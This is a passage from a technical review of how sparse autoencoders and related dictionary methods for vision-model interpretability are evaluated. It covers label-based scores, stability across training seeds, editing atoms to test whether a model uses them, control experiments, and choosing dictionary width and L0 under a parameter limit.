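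On COCO, with a low threshold for separation, two models built on Matryoshka SAEs had polysemanticity scores of 33 and 39 per cent, and one built on a plain SAE scored 62 per cent. The models also differ in other ways, including their backbones in some cases, so the gap isn't all due to the type of SAE. A model that clusters image segments with k-means scored 38 per cent, which fits the ADE20K results, where k-means produced pure concepts that covered few classes. The polysemanticity score doesn't measure coverage, so it can't be used to find what a dictionary has missed.

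An older measure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, has a vision-language model describe each concept's regions and measures how varied the descriptions are. It ranked the same two Matryoshka models among the most polysemantic. Alshami and colleagues attribute this ranking to problems with the descriptions and masks. Their score correlated more strongly with human judgements (0.51 against 0.18), though they don't show that the difference is statistically significant. Computing their score for 2,405 images took 35 to 52 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

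CBM-Bench also measures whether a dictionary's atoms point in different directions. For each atom, it averages the cosine similarity to every other atom, counting negative values as zero, and subtracts that average from one. This score is too lenient to be of much use. A dictionary of random vectors in 768 dimensions would score about 0.99, and in a dictionary of 8,192 atoms, an exact duplicate lowers an atom's score by only about 0.0001.

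### Matching groups of atoms to annotations

The label-based scores described so far allow only one atom per class. Beattie and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that people can't browse a dictionary whose atoms make sense only in combination. But the limit penalizes a dictionary that splits a concept across several atoms. Suppose three atoms each respond to a different third of the birds with striped bellies, and to nothing else. Each has perfect precision but a recall of ⅓, so its F1 score is 0.5, even though the three together find every bird with a striped belly.

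Klotz and colleagues therefore match each annotated concept to a small group of atoms. They used class tokens from CLIP's ViT-L and DINOv2's ViT-S, so their atoms describe whole images. The annotations were 312 attributes of birds in the CUB dataset and 80 kinds of object in COCO. Treating each atom as simply on or off, the method works as follows:

1. Choose the atom that best matches the images with the annotation, giving precision more weight than recall.
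2. Set aside the images that this atom accounts for.
3. Choose the atom that best matches the images that remain.
4. Continue until another atom no longer improves the group's F1 score, or the group has three atoms.

Groups of atoms matched the annotations better than single atoms did, but much less well than classifiers trained on the labels. The class tokens therefore contained some annotated information that was missing from the matched atoms.

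Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the scores could distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones and from random activations. Their matching score was clearly lower for both. The average Monosemanticity Score hardly changed, but Pach and colleagues designed it for individual atoms, not whole dictionaries. A measure of how well codes preserve the similarities between images was even higher for the untrained SAE. It is therefore worth computing any automatic score for an untrained dictionary of the same size before using it.

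A good match can still reflect context, as with tennis and balls. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, or whether a scene contains an umbrella. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs for birds and 2,534 for COCO. If a group of atoms represents the attribute, it should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Their score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones.

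For birds, dictionaries that matched the annotations better also tended to respond better to the edits. For COCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups and negative for single atoms. Agreement with labels is therefore weaker evidence in busy scenes, where objects often appear together. The researchers estimate that up to about 10 per cent of the bird pairs still contain editing errors.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

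The main objection to label-based scores is that a dictionary may contain real concepts that the annotators left out. mAP and coverage start from the labels, so they give no credit for an unlabelled concept but don't count it as a mistake. Purity does count it as a mistake, as in the example of the wheel atom. Choosing a dictionary by any of these scores favours the annotators' vocabulary, so a dictionary of textures or lighting effects may score lower than one of furniture.

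Annotations can leave out much of what a network relies on to classify images. PartImageNet, which marks parts of animals and objects, has 40 kinds of part for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues report that a classifier given the correct part labels identified only about 12 per cent of images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 77 per cent. Labels can also be wrong for a particular image, since CUB's class-level labels list a bird's typical attributes even when they aren't visible in the photograph.

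A low score can therefore reflect a poor dictionary or poor labels. Using several kinds of label is better than dropping labels altogether, because some automatic scores can't even identify an untrained dictionary. Choi and Lim tested one SAE on six datasets and found weaknesses that a test on objects alone would have missed. The average F1 scores were 0.83 for objects, 0.81 for facial attributes, 0.78 for both backgrounds and actions, 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions.

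Coarse labels can also be used to decide which atoms an expert should examine. Beattie and colleagues did this with pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. They recorded each atom's highest activation in each image and calculated *P*, the probability that a random image of one subspecies activates the atom more than a random image of the other. They then ranked atoms by 2|*P* − ½|, which is 0 when the atom separates the subspecies no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. The ranking requires only subspecies labels, not labels for parts of the wing.

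A co-author who specialises in these butterflies examined the top five atoms for each of three pairs of subspecies. Twelve of the 15 matched traits that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. One atom's top image for a subspecies was mislabelled. Two other atoms were too diffuse to interpret with confidence. The last responded to a white patch on the upper forewing, which isn't a well-documented difference between that pair. It could be a new diagnostic trait or a quirk of the photographs, and telling which would take more specimens.

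## Testing whether concepts recur and whether the model uses them

An atom can match a label well and still be an accident of one training run, or represent something in the activations that has no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for the first problem by training the dictionary again and checking whether the atom reappears. They test for the second by changing the atom's weight and checking whether the output changes.

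### Matching atoms between two runs

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds list their atoms in different orders, so the atoms have to be paired up before anyone can compare them. Suppose one run finds an eye, a wheel and stripes, and a second run finds three atoms that nobody has named yet. These are the cosine similarities:

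| First run | Atom 1: (0, 1, 0) | Atom 2: (1, 0, 0) | Atom 3: (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye: (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel: (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stripes: (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs the eye with atom 2, the wheel with atom 1 and stripes with atom 3. The average similarity of these pairs, (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.87, is the decoder cosine similarity. Another measure is the number of pairs above a similarity threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.7, at which two of the three atoms recur.

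A quicker method compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other run and lets several atoms share a neighbour. If we start from the second run, atom 3 is nearest to the wheel, with a similarity of 0.8, so all three atoms would count as recurring even though none of them matches stripes well. On real dictionaries the two methods usually give similar results.

Matching atoms can still have different codes. Suppose both runs have the same eye atom, but the second encoder misses faint eyes. On four patches, the atom's weights are 1, 1, 2 and 0 in the first run and 0, 0, 2 and 0 in the second. The cosine similarity between the two atoms is 1, but the correlation between their weights is 0.82. Averaging this correlation over all pairs of matched atoms gives a measure of code consistency.

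### How much changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 atoms and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched atoms between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of atoms were shared. For wider SAEs on a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. The share of atoms without a match fell slowly as more runs were compared. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's atoms had no match in any of the other eight.

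Shared atoms were easier to explain on average, but some unshared atoms also had very good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, yet its similarity to its matched atom in the other run was only 0.10. An atom with a convincing explanation may therefore be missing from the dictionary learned in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

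Vision backbones have the same problem. Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 in their work on archetypal SAEs, which keep atoms close to weighted averages of real activations. They measured stability as the decoder cosine similarity between runs. Convex NMF, a variant of NMF, also builds its atoms from real activations.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Highest similarity between two atoms in one dictionary |
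|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as the NMF variants and explained almost as much variance as TopK. We can't tell from TopK's stability score of 0.542 how many atoms recurred, because the score would be about the same if half recurred exactly and the rest not at all, or if every atom turned by 57 degrees.

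The archetypal result may partly reflect how training starts. In the published code, each atom starts at one of a fixed set of k-means centres. If all runs use the same centres, their dictionaries start out identical, whereas those of ordinary SAEs differ. Computing new centres for each run, from different images, would be a harder test. Judging from the dictionaries' reported ranks, one direction also accounts for about 17 per cent of the archetypal atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK. This makes even unrelated archetypal atoms look somewhat alike.

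Fel and colleagues also tested the dictionaries on collages of four known objects, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. Each dictionary had as many atoms as the set had objects. On DINOv2, the best atom for each object detected whether the object was present with an average accuracy of 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.81 for TopK. The TopK result is weaker than it looks because, with 20 objects, always answering "absent" is right 80 per cent of the time.

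### ConSDL's tests

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL, which solves for each code instead of using an encoder, on artificial activations with 768 numbers each. They generated these from a known dictionary, with about 60 atoms active at a time. When all atoms were equally common, the average similarity between TopK's atoms and the true ones fell steeply as the dictionary grew:

| Atoms | TopK's similarity to the true atoms |
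|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.181 |

The last figure is close to chance. Among 12,288 random directions, the nearest to a given atom would have a similarity of about 0.14. Part of the fall may come from having fewer examples of each atom. Every test used a million activations, so an average atom was active about 19,500 times in the smallest dictionary and 4,900 times in the largest. But ConSDL recovered the atoms almost perfectly from the same amount of data, even when some atoms were much more common than others. The artificial data suit ConSDL because each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, as the method assumes.

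Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, so Choi and colleagues compared runs with each other. They used two vision and two language backbones, three dictionary widths and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionary consistency and 0.78 for code consistency, which is 17.6 and 35.9 per cent above the average of six kinds of SAE. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the gains were 1.9 per cent for dictionaries and 13.3 per cent for codes, so the main improvement is in the codes.

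For the two vision backbones, the averages were:

| Backbone and measure | TopK | Matryoshka | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, dictionary | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, codes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, dictionary | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, codes | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

Matryoshka SAEs changed most between runs. Yet in experiments by Beattie and colleagues, which used a different backbone and settings, a Matryoshka SAE rediscovered more ADE20K classes than any other method. Even with those differences, the contrast is a reason not to choose a dictionary by its label scores alone.

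Choi and colleagues chose the sparsity setting for ConSDL and the standard SAE partly by dictionary consistency, which favours these methods on that measure. However, in the CLIP configuration where they varied ConSDL's settings, several other settings also beat the best SAE. The comparison leaves out archetypal SAEs, so it doesn't show whether ConSDL is more consistent than they are.

### Why a stable dictionary can be wrong

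Runs of the same method share its constraints, so they can all produce the same error. PCA finds the same atoms every time, but in the earlier example of four patches, those atoms were blends of eye and wheel.

Choi and colleagues' artificial data include a similar case. MP-SAE, a type of SAE, selects atoms one at a time, each time taking the one that best explains what is left of the activation. In a test with 6,144 atoms of unequal frequency, the atoms it learned in different runs had an average similarity of 0.64 with each other but only 0.25 with the true atoms. The code correlation between runs was 0.10, which would have been a warning even without the true dictionary. Across all the artificial tests, though, more consistent methods generally recovered more of the truth, with a correlation between consistency and recovery of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes.

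Near-duplicate atoms can also inflate the score. Without its penalty on similar atoms, ConSDL had a dictionary consistency of 0.85 on CLIP. Removing the near-duplicates afterwards lowered this to 0.78, the same as with the penalty.

But an atom that fails to recur may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They classed atoms as stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and as unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. As a group, the unstable atoms still covered much the same subspace in every run. Atoms that tile a circular concept would behave like this. It is therefore worth comparing the subspaces that groups of atoms span before dismissing the atoms as noise.

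Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary by pooling the atoms from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE of the same width. This method could suit someone who can do several training runs but can store only one dictionary, although the result would need to be tested in vision.

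### Suppressing and adding atoms

Even a concept that recurs in every run may play no part in the model's decisions. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, test for this by editing activations:

1. Compute the code **f** for an activation **x**, and the reconstruction **x̂**.
2. Save the reconstruction error, **e** = **x** − **x̂**.
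3. Change the weight of one atom, for example to zero, and rebuild the activation.
4. Add **e** back and pass the result through the rest of the model.
5. Compare the output with the original output.

If the weight of atom **d**ₖ changes from *f*ₖ to *f*′ₖ, the edited activation is

**x′** = **x** + (*f*′ₖ − *f*ₖ) **d**ₖ

so everything except the chosen atom's contribution stays as it was. Suppose a patch has the activation (2, 3, 2.5), and the eye (2, 0, 1) and wheel (0, 3, 1) from the earlier example rebuild it as (2, 3, 2). With the "bus" weights (0, 1, 1), the class score is 5.5. Removing the eye and adding the error back gives (0, 3, 1.5) and a score of 4.5, a drop of 1. Without the error, the activation would be (0, 3, 1) and the score 4. The drop would then be 1.5, and a third of it would have nothing to do with the eye.

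Stevens and colleagues applied this to a bird classifier built on CLIP's ViT-B, using an SAE with 24,576 atoms. The classifier labelled one photograph "blue jay". They selected the bird's wing, where the strongest atom seemed to represent "blue feathers", judging by the images that activated it most. When they suppressed that atom, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

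They also trained a linear segmentation head on DINOv2's patch tokens, using ADE20K's labels. They suppressed a "sand" atom in every patch of a photograph and passed the edited tokens through the last transformer block to the head. Patches previously labelled "sand" became "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels of the other patches hardly changed.

The size of these changes is less informative than their pattern. When a linear classifier is applied directly to the edited activation, a class score changes by (*f*′ₖ − *f*ₖ)(**d**ₖ · **w**), so changing any atom that isn't at right angles to the class weights **w** has some effect. The head's predictions changed to plausible alternatives in the right places and stayed the same elsewhere, which supports the name "sand". But the evidence consists mainly of selected examples, and success rates over many atoms would be more convincing. Stevens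 and colleagues also trained the heads, so the results show which concepts those heads use. Testing whether the backbone's later layers use a concept requires editing an earlier layer and measuring what changes downstream.

Suppressing an atom tests whether an output depends on it, while adding the atom tests whether it is enough to produce that output. If an atom is correctly named "blue feathers", adding it to the activations for a photograph of a nutcracker should make "blue jay" a more likely prediction. Large additions are riskier because they can produce activations that the backbone would never compute from a real image.

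### Turning an edited activation into an image

Even when editing an atom changes a prediction, it can be unclear which visual property the atom represents. An atom that is active on a bird's pale tail might represent the colour, the pose or the fact that the bird is flying. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the effect of an edit visible as an image. They scaled an atom's weight in the patches where it was most active, ran the last block of the backbone, and used a separately trained decoder to turn the patch tokens back into an image. Like Stevens and colleagues, they changed only the atom's own contribution, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. Increasing the tail atom's weight made the feathers whiter, which suggests that the atom represents colour.

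To measure how much such images help, they gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from OpenAI, different kinds of evidence about an atom. The model then had to predict which of two new images would activate the atom more. Each test covered 1,000 atoms with five pairs of images per atom, and guessing would score 50 per cent. These are the results for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet:

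| Evidence about the atom | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Most active images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Most active images and edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Most and least active images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Most active, least active and edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped with birds but not with ImageNet's broader range of subjects. Adding real images that barely activate the atom helped more in both cases and needs no decoder, so these images are a better starting point for naming atoms when resources are limited. Across four datasets and two backbones, adding the edits to both kinds of real image improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by up to 1.8 percentage points.

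The edits moved the chosen atom's activity in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of cases for patch atoms and 87.0 per cent for class-token atoms. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAEs and the decoder. A picture that doesn't change as expected is therefore weak evidence against an atom's name.

The decoder can't take class tokens as input, so to edit a class-token atom they used gradients to find the patch atoms that influence it most, and changed those together. For comparison, they moved the same patches by the same total amount directly along the gradient. The gradient edits ruined the image once they exceeded about 1 per cent of the patch tokens' combined norm, but the patch-atom edits could be much larger without doing so. With 32 or more patch atoms, the edits were also more selective, changing the target more relative to other class-token atoms.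 This links local patterns to a concept for the whole image, but it doesn't test whether a classifier relies on that concept.

### Controls

Any large enough edit will change the output, so a result needs a comparison with edits to random atoms. These edits should have the same size and affect the same patches, and the random atoms should be active about as often as the tested atom. If editing a "blue feathers" atom changes the prediction to a bird without blue, and editing each of 99 random atoms does not, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Random directions are a weaker test than random atoms because they may lie outside the part of the space that the backbone uses.

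Gerasimov and colleagues accounted for how often atoms were active when comparing their effects in GPT-2. Stable atoms, the ones that recurred, were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable atoms on 0.18 per cent, so switching off equal numbers would have biased the comparison towards the stable atoms. The researchers therefore switched off four times as many unstable atoms. The unstable atoms still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

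If a method passes the SAE's reconstruction to the model without adding the reconstruction error back, the right baseline is the output from the unedited reconstruction, not from the original activation. Otherwise, the measured effect of an edit includes the effect of the reconstruction error. Adding the error back avoids this problem but can hide a real effect, because the error may contain some of the concept. Other atoms may contain some of it too, especially in a dictionary that splits concepts. If suppressing one wheel atom changes nothing, the model may still be detecting the wheel from the error or the other atoms. Suppressing all the related atoms together is a better test.

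Finally, the whole procedure should be repeated on an untrained backbone with the same architecture but random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on untrained language models can still yield atoms with plausible automatic descriptions. This control is particularly important for images because they contain a lot of structure before any learning. In the NAVE experiment, clusters from an untrained ViT-S located the object in 45 per cent of images. An untrained backbone could also pass the repetition test, since its activations stay the same from one dictionary to the next. It might even reproduce the blue jay result, because blue is present in the pixel values and a classifier could learn to use it without the backbone being trained.

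## Choosing the dictionary size

A dictionary's width determines how many weights it needs. Its L0, the average number of active atoms, affects how accurate and readable the codes are but adds no weights. A user with a tight limit on parameters therefore has to keep the width small, but can vary L0 freely to see how good the codes can get at a given width.

### What each atom costs

For *m* atoms and activations of length *d*, an SAE's encoder and decoder together have 2*dm* weights. Adding one threshold per atom and the shared offset of *d* numbers gives the full count:

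2*dm* + *d* + *m*

With 16,384 atoms, this comes to about 57 per cent of the weights in DINOv3's ViT-S, 29 per cent of those in ViT-B and 11 per cent of those in ViT-L. Rearranging the formula gives the widest dictionary that fits a limit of *W* weights:

*m* = (*W* − *d*) / (2*d* + 1)

Five million weights are enough for 6,501 atoms with ViT-S, 3,252 with ViT-B or 2,439 with ViT-L.

At a fixed expansion factor *r*, the width is *rd* and the main term becomes 2*rd*², so doubling the activation length *d* quadruples the dictionary's parameter count. A transformer block's 12*d*² weights also grow with *d*², so a dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 is always as large as 2⅔ blocks. That is about 22 per cent of a 12-block backbone such as ViT-S or ViT-B, and 11 per cent of the 24-block ViT-L.

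Other designs need far fewer weights. These are the costs for ViT-S, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation:

| Dictionary | Stored weights | Operations to find one code |
|---|---|---|
| 25 atoms from k-means | 9,600 | 19,000 |
| SAE, 16,384 atoms | 12.6 million | 12.6 million |
| The same SAE without its decoder | 6.3 million | 12.6 million |
| 16,384 atoms without an encoder | 6.3 million | about 870 million |

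The last row assumes ConSDL's method, which solves for each code separately. For 12,288 atoms on CLIP's ViT-B, Choi and colleagues report 1,302 million operations per code, compared with 18.9 million for a standard SAE. The ratio is 69 because ConSDL multiplies by the dictionary twice in each of its 30 solver steps and five refitting steps, except the first step, which starts from an empty code and needs only one multiplication. At the same ratio, finding codes for all 196 patches of a photograph with the dictionary in the table would take about 170 billion operations. ViT-S needs about 9 billion to process the photograph, and an SAE encoder would add 2.5 billion.

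A device that only reports which concepts are present doesn't need the decoder after training. Dropping it saves as much memory as dropping the encoder, without the extra computation. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026), for example, used only the encoder to generate the codes for its interpretability test. An encoder-free dictionary has a memory advantage only if the device must also rebuild or edit activations, which requires the decoder.

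During training, the stored activations take up far more space than the dictionary. At two bytes per number, the 16,384-atom SAE for ViT-S takes only 25 megabytes, while the activations for 100 million patches take 77 gigabytes. A narrower dictionary therefore saves little disk space. Sampling four patches from each ImageNet photograph reduces the ViT-S activations to about 4 gigabytes, and the same stored activations can be used to train dictionaries of every width being compared.

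### What more atoms add

Pach and colleagues varied the expansion factor from 1 to 64 in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. These are their results for Matryoshka SAEs with about 20 active atoms, trained on the final output of CLIP's ViT-L, which has 768 numbers per image:

| Expansion factor | Atoms | Weights | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity | Best atom |
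|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1.2 million | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 74.1% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 18.9 million | 77.6% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 75.5 million | 78.2% | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Raising the expansion factor from 1 to 4 added 3.5 million weights and explained another 7.3 per cent of the variance, while raising it from 16 to 64 added 57 million weights and explained only another 0.6 per cent. Average monosemanticity peaked at a factor of 4, but the number of atoms above any given score kept rising with width. A wider dictionary can therefore contain more good atoms but be more tedious to search. The highest monosemanticity score is little help in choosing a width, because it may only reflect a very narrow atom.

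The benefit of width also depends on the layer. Raising the factor from 1 to 64 increased the variance explained by 11.4 percentage points at the final output but by only 1.7 points at layer 11. All these SAEs used one vector per image, so the best factor for patch tokens may differ.

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) found that a larger factor worked best in *Med-SegLens*, where they trained BatchTopK SAEs on models that outline tumours and other structures in brain scans. They compared factors of 8, 16 and 32, with an average of 32 active atoms, and chose 16 as the best compromise. The smallest dictionary had broad atoms that were harder to interpret, while the largest split features more finely and had a much higher share of dead atoms. They judged qualitatively which atoms were too broad.

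An expansion factor is a convenient way to describe a dictionary's size but a poor way to choose it, because it doesn't reflect how varied the images are, how much data there is or how fine a distinction the user needs.

### DisParQ and a small shared vocabulary

A method can also keep the number of concepts low by recording variations separately. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, did this without labels, mainly on DINOv2's base model. Their method works as follows:

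1. Combine the patch tokens from the last four blocks and enlarge their grid to 32 × 32 positions.
2. Compare every position with 1,024 learned vectors, called prototypes, and keep the 16 that score highest across the image.
3. Assign each position to exactly one of those 16.
4. For each region, record how it differs from its prototype as a short code, called an attribute. A prototype might represent wheels, for example, and its attributes different types of wheel.
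5. Train a small transformer to predict the backbone's class token from the prototypes, their positions and their attributes alone.

A linear classifier trained on the predicted class tokens reached 83.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4 per cent for the backbone's own class tokens. In a separate test, 120 participants matched a DisParQ concept to the correct one of four image regions 69 per cent of the time, compared with 60 and 53 per cent for two other methods and 25 per cent by chance.

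The prototypes need only 0.8 million weights, but each has its own tables for encoding attributes, and these add about 50 million (1,024 × 64 × 768). The small transformer adds another 23 million, making the complete system nearly as large as ViT-B. Sharing one set of tables among all the prototypes would cut the 50 million weights to about 49,000, and in a test on PartImageNet, sharing lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. A user who wants only the concept maps can leave out the attributes and the transformer after training.

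Pardyl and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes and how many an image could use. These are some of the results on PartImageNet, in per cent:

| Prototypes | Used per image | Purity | Consistency | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 69.7 | 3.8 | 90.0 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 81.5 | 16.3 | 89.5 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 76.8 | 15.9 | 89.8 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 89.3 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 85.5 | 5.8 | 89.9 |

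Purity here is the share of the object's area where the part label is the most common one for the assigned prototype. Consistency takes the best single prototype for each kind of part and measures how well the two overlap across images. If eight prototypes each cover one type of wheel, all eight can be pure, but none covers most of the wheels. This explains how purity can rise while consistency falls. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have helped in choosing between these settings.

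Each row comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The most consistent setting had the fewest prototypes tested, and an even smaller set might do better. The number of prototypes used per image differs from L0, since each position has only one prototype.

Ordinary SAEs showed a similar trade-off when Pardyl and colleagues used them to find matching object parts. They compared an SAE with 1,024 atoms to one with 49,152, which has 48 times as many weights. With the wider dictionary, the top result showed the right part 48.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.9, but the mean average precision over the whole ranking fell from 11.8 to 8.0 per cent. Finer atoms seem to help find one close match but not every example. The test kept only the 16 strongest atoms in each image, which may have put the wider dictionary at a disadvantage.

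### Dead, unreliable and split atoms

A dead atom takes up as many weights as a useful one. Atoms can die because the dictionary is too wide for the data or because it was poorly trained. DisParQ replaces prototypes that fall out of use during training. When Pardyl and colleagues switched this off, purity fell by 13.4 percentage points and consistency by 8.5, averaged over three runs. Replacing or reviving dead atoms is therefore worth trying before reducing the width. Deleting any that remain saves 2*d* + 1 weights per atom, or 769 with ViT-S, and does not change the codes of images that never activated them.

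Other atoms are active but don't recur when training is repeated. Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on CLIP's ViT-B and found that about 4,000 atoms of a standard SAE recurred across runs with a similarity above 0.7, compared with about 9,000 for ConSDL. About two-thirds of the standard SAE's weights therefore went to atoms that might not recur in another run. As width increased, the number of recurring atoms kept growing for ConSDL but grew more slowly or levelled off for most SAEs. This adds to the evidence from artificial data that wide SAEs can fail to recover the true atoms.

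Splitting depends on the method as well as the width. In the same comparison, the standard SAE and ConSDL dictionaries had the same width and about 128 active atoms. One atom in the SAE responded to beer bottles and related objects in general, while ConSDL had five similar atoms for more specific features, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A user who needs broad concepts may therefore need a different method, not just a smaller dictionary.

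### What more active atoms add

Pach and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 1, 10, 20 and 50 active atoms. The variance explained rose from 31 to 61, 67 and 75 per cent, while average monosemanticity fell from 0.37 to 0.19, 0.16 and 0.07. (The paper gives the expansion factor as 16, but the results for 20 active atoms are identical to its results for a factor of 1, so these dictionaries probably had 768 atoms.)

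A dictionary of 768 atoms with 50 active appears to have explained slightly more variance than one of 3,072 atoms with 20 active, using a quarter of the weights. But average monosemanticity was 0.07 for the smaller dictionary and 0.23 for the larger one. Raising L0, the number of active atoms, reduces reconstruction error without adding weights, but makes the atoms harder to interpret.

Changing the training can reduce this trade-off. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) studied TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms, trained on whole-image vectors from three backbones. TopK discards every score below the *k* highest, so training does not stop an atom from scoring just below the cut on thousands of unrelated images. The paper's first penalty pushes these discarded scores towards zero. It applies only to atoms that TopK selects at least once in the batch, because penalising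 unused atoms would suppress them further and leave more of them dead.

With a ViT-L trained on labels, reducing *k* from 64 to 32 raised average monosemanticity on ImageNet from 0.24 to 0.35 but lowered the variance explained from 81 to 78 per cent. Adding the penalty at *k* = 64 raised monosemanticity to 0.31 and left the variance explained at 81 per cent. With both the penalty and *k* = 32, monosemanticity reached 0.47. The gains were smaller on CLIP and SigLIP2, a similar model trained on images and text. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on monosemanticity in validation images, which favours the method on that measure. However, the atoms also matched ImageNet's class labels better.

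Their other penalty divides the sum of the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. With four atoms, scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give a ratio of 1, and scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2. The squared ratio, here 1 and 4, is the effective number of active atoms. Penalising the ratio concentrates each code on fewer atoms, so reconstruction worsens less when a user changes *k* after training. One stored dictionary can then provide both short and detailed codes. Neither penalty adds weights, but this one tended to increase the number of dead atoms, while the penalty on discarded scores tended to reduce it.

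### Choosing width and L0 under a limit

A practical procedure is to start with the largest dictionary that fits and test whether a smaller one does as well:

1. Decide what the limit covers. If it applies only to the finished dictionary, training can start with more atoms, and the decoder may not count.
2. Calculate the largest possible width. For ViT-S and five million weights, it is 6,501 atoms, so 6,144 is a convenient choice.
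3. Check that there is enough data. An average atom is active on *T* × L0/*m* of the *T* activations. With 200 photographs, 6,144 atoms and an L0 of 32, that is only about 200 patches, and rare atoms will have far fewer.
4. Train dictionaries at the full width, a quarter and a sixteenth, each with an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. These nine runs can share one table of activations.
5. On images kept out of training, measure the unexplained variance and count the dead and near-duplicate atoms. At each L0, note where a fourfold increase in width stops making much difference.
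6. Train the two or three best candidates again with a new seed. Count the atoms that recur, then examine a random sample of them alongside atoms from an untrained dictionary.
7. Choose the smallest dictionary that distinguishes the concepts the user needs. If two are equally good, take the one with the lower L0.

No single score can replace these checks. Chiaburu and colleagues compared common measures, including reconstruction error, sparsity and monosemanticity, with a test of how well a language model can explain an atom. The language model guesses the atom's concept from captions of image patches and the atom's activations. A model then uses that guess to predict the atom's activations on other patches, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The common measures did not correlate with one another or with this score.

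The signs of a poor width are easiest to see by comparing neighbouring sizes:

| What to check | Too few atoms | Too many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Falls sharply when width increases | Hardly changes when width decreases |
| Images that activate an atom | Several unrelated things, or concepts the user needs to separate | A few nearly identical photographs |
| Atoms for one object part | None, or one shared with other parts | Several, each missing most examples |
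| Unused or repeated atoms | Few | Many, even after changes to training |
| Repeated training | Most added atoms recur | Few added atoms recur |

Some of these signs can also come from a poor choice of L0. If L0 is too low, the reconstruction misses details even when the dictionary has atoms for them. If it is too high, an atom may respond weakly to many unrelated images. Changing L0 takes another training run but no extra weights, so it is worth trying before widening the dictionary.

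## Choosing the backbone size

The backbone usually has far more weights than the dictionary paired with it. Using ViT-S instead of ViT-L saves about 280 million weights, so anyone working under a parameter limit needs to know whether the smaller model's concepts are worse, and by how much.

### What superposition predicts

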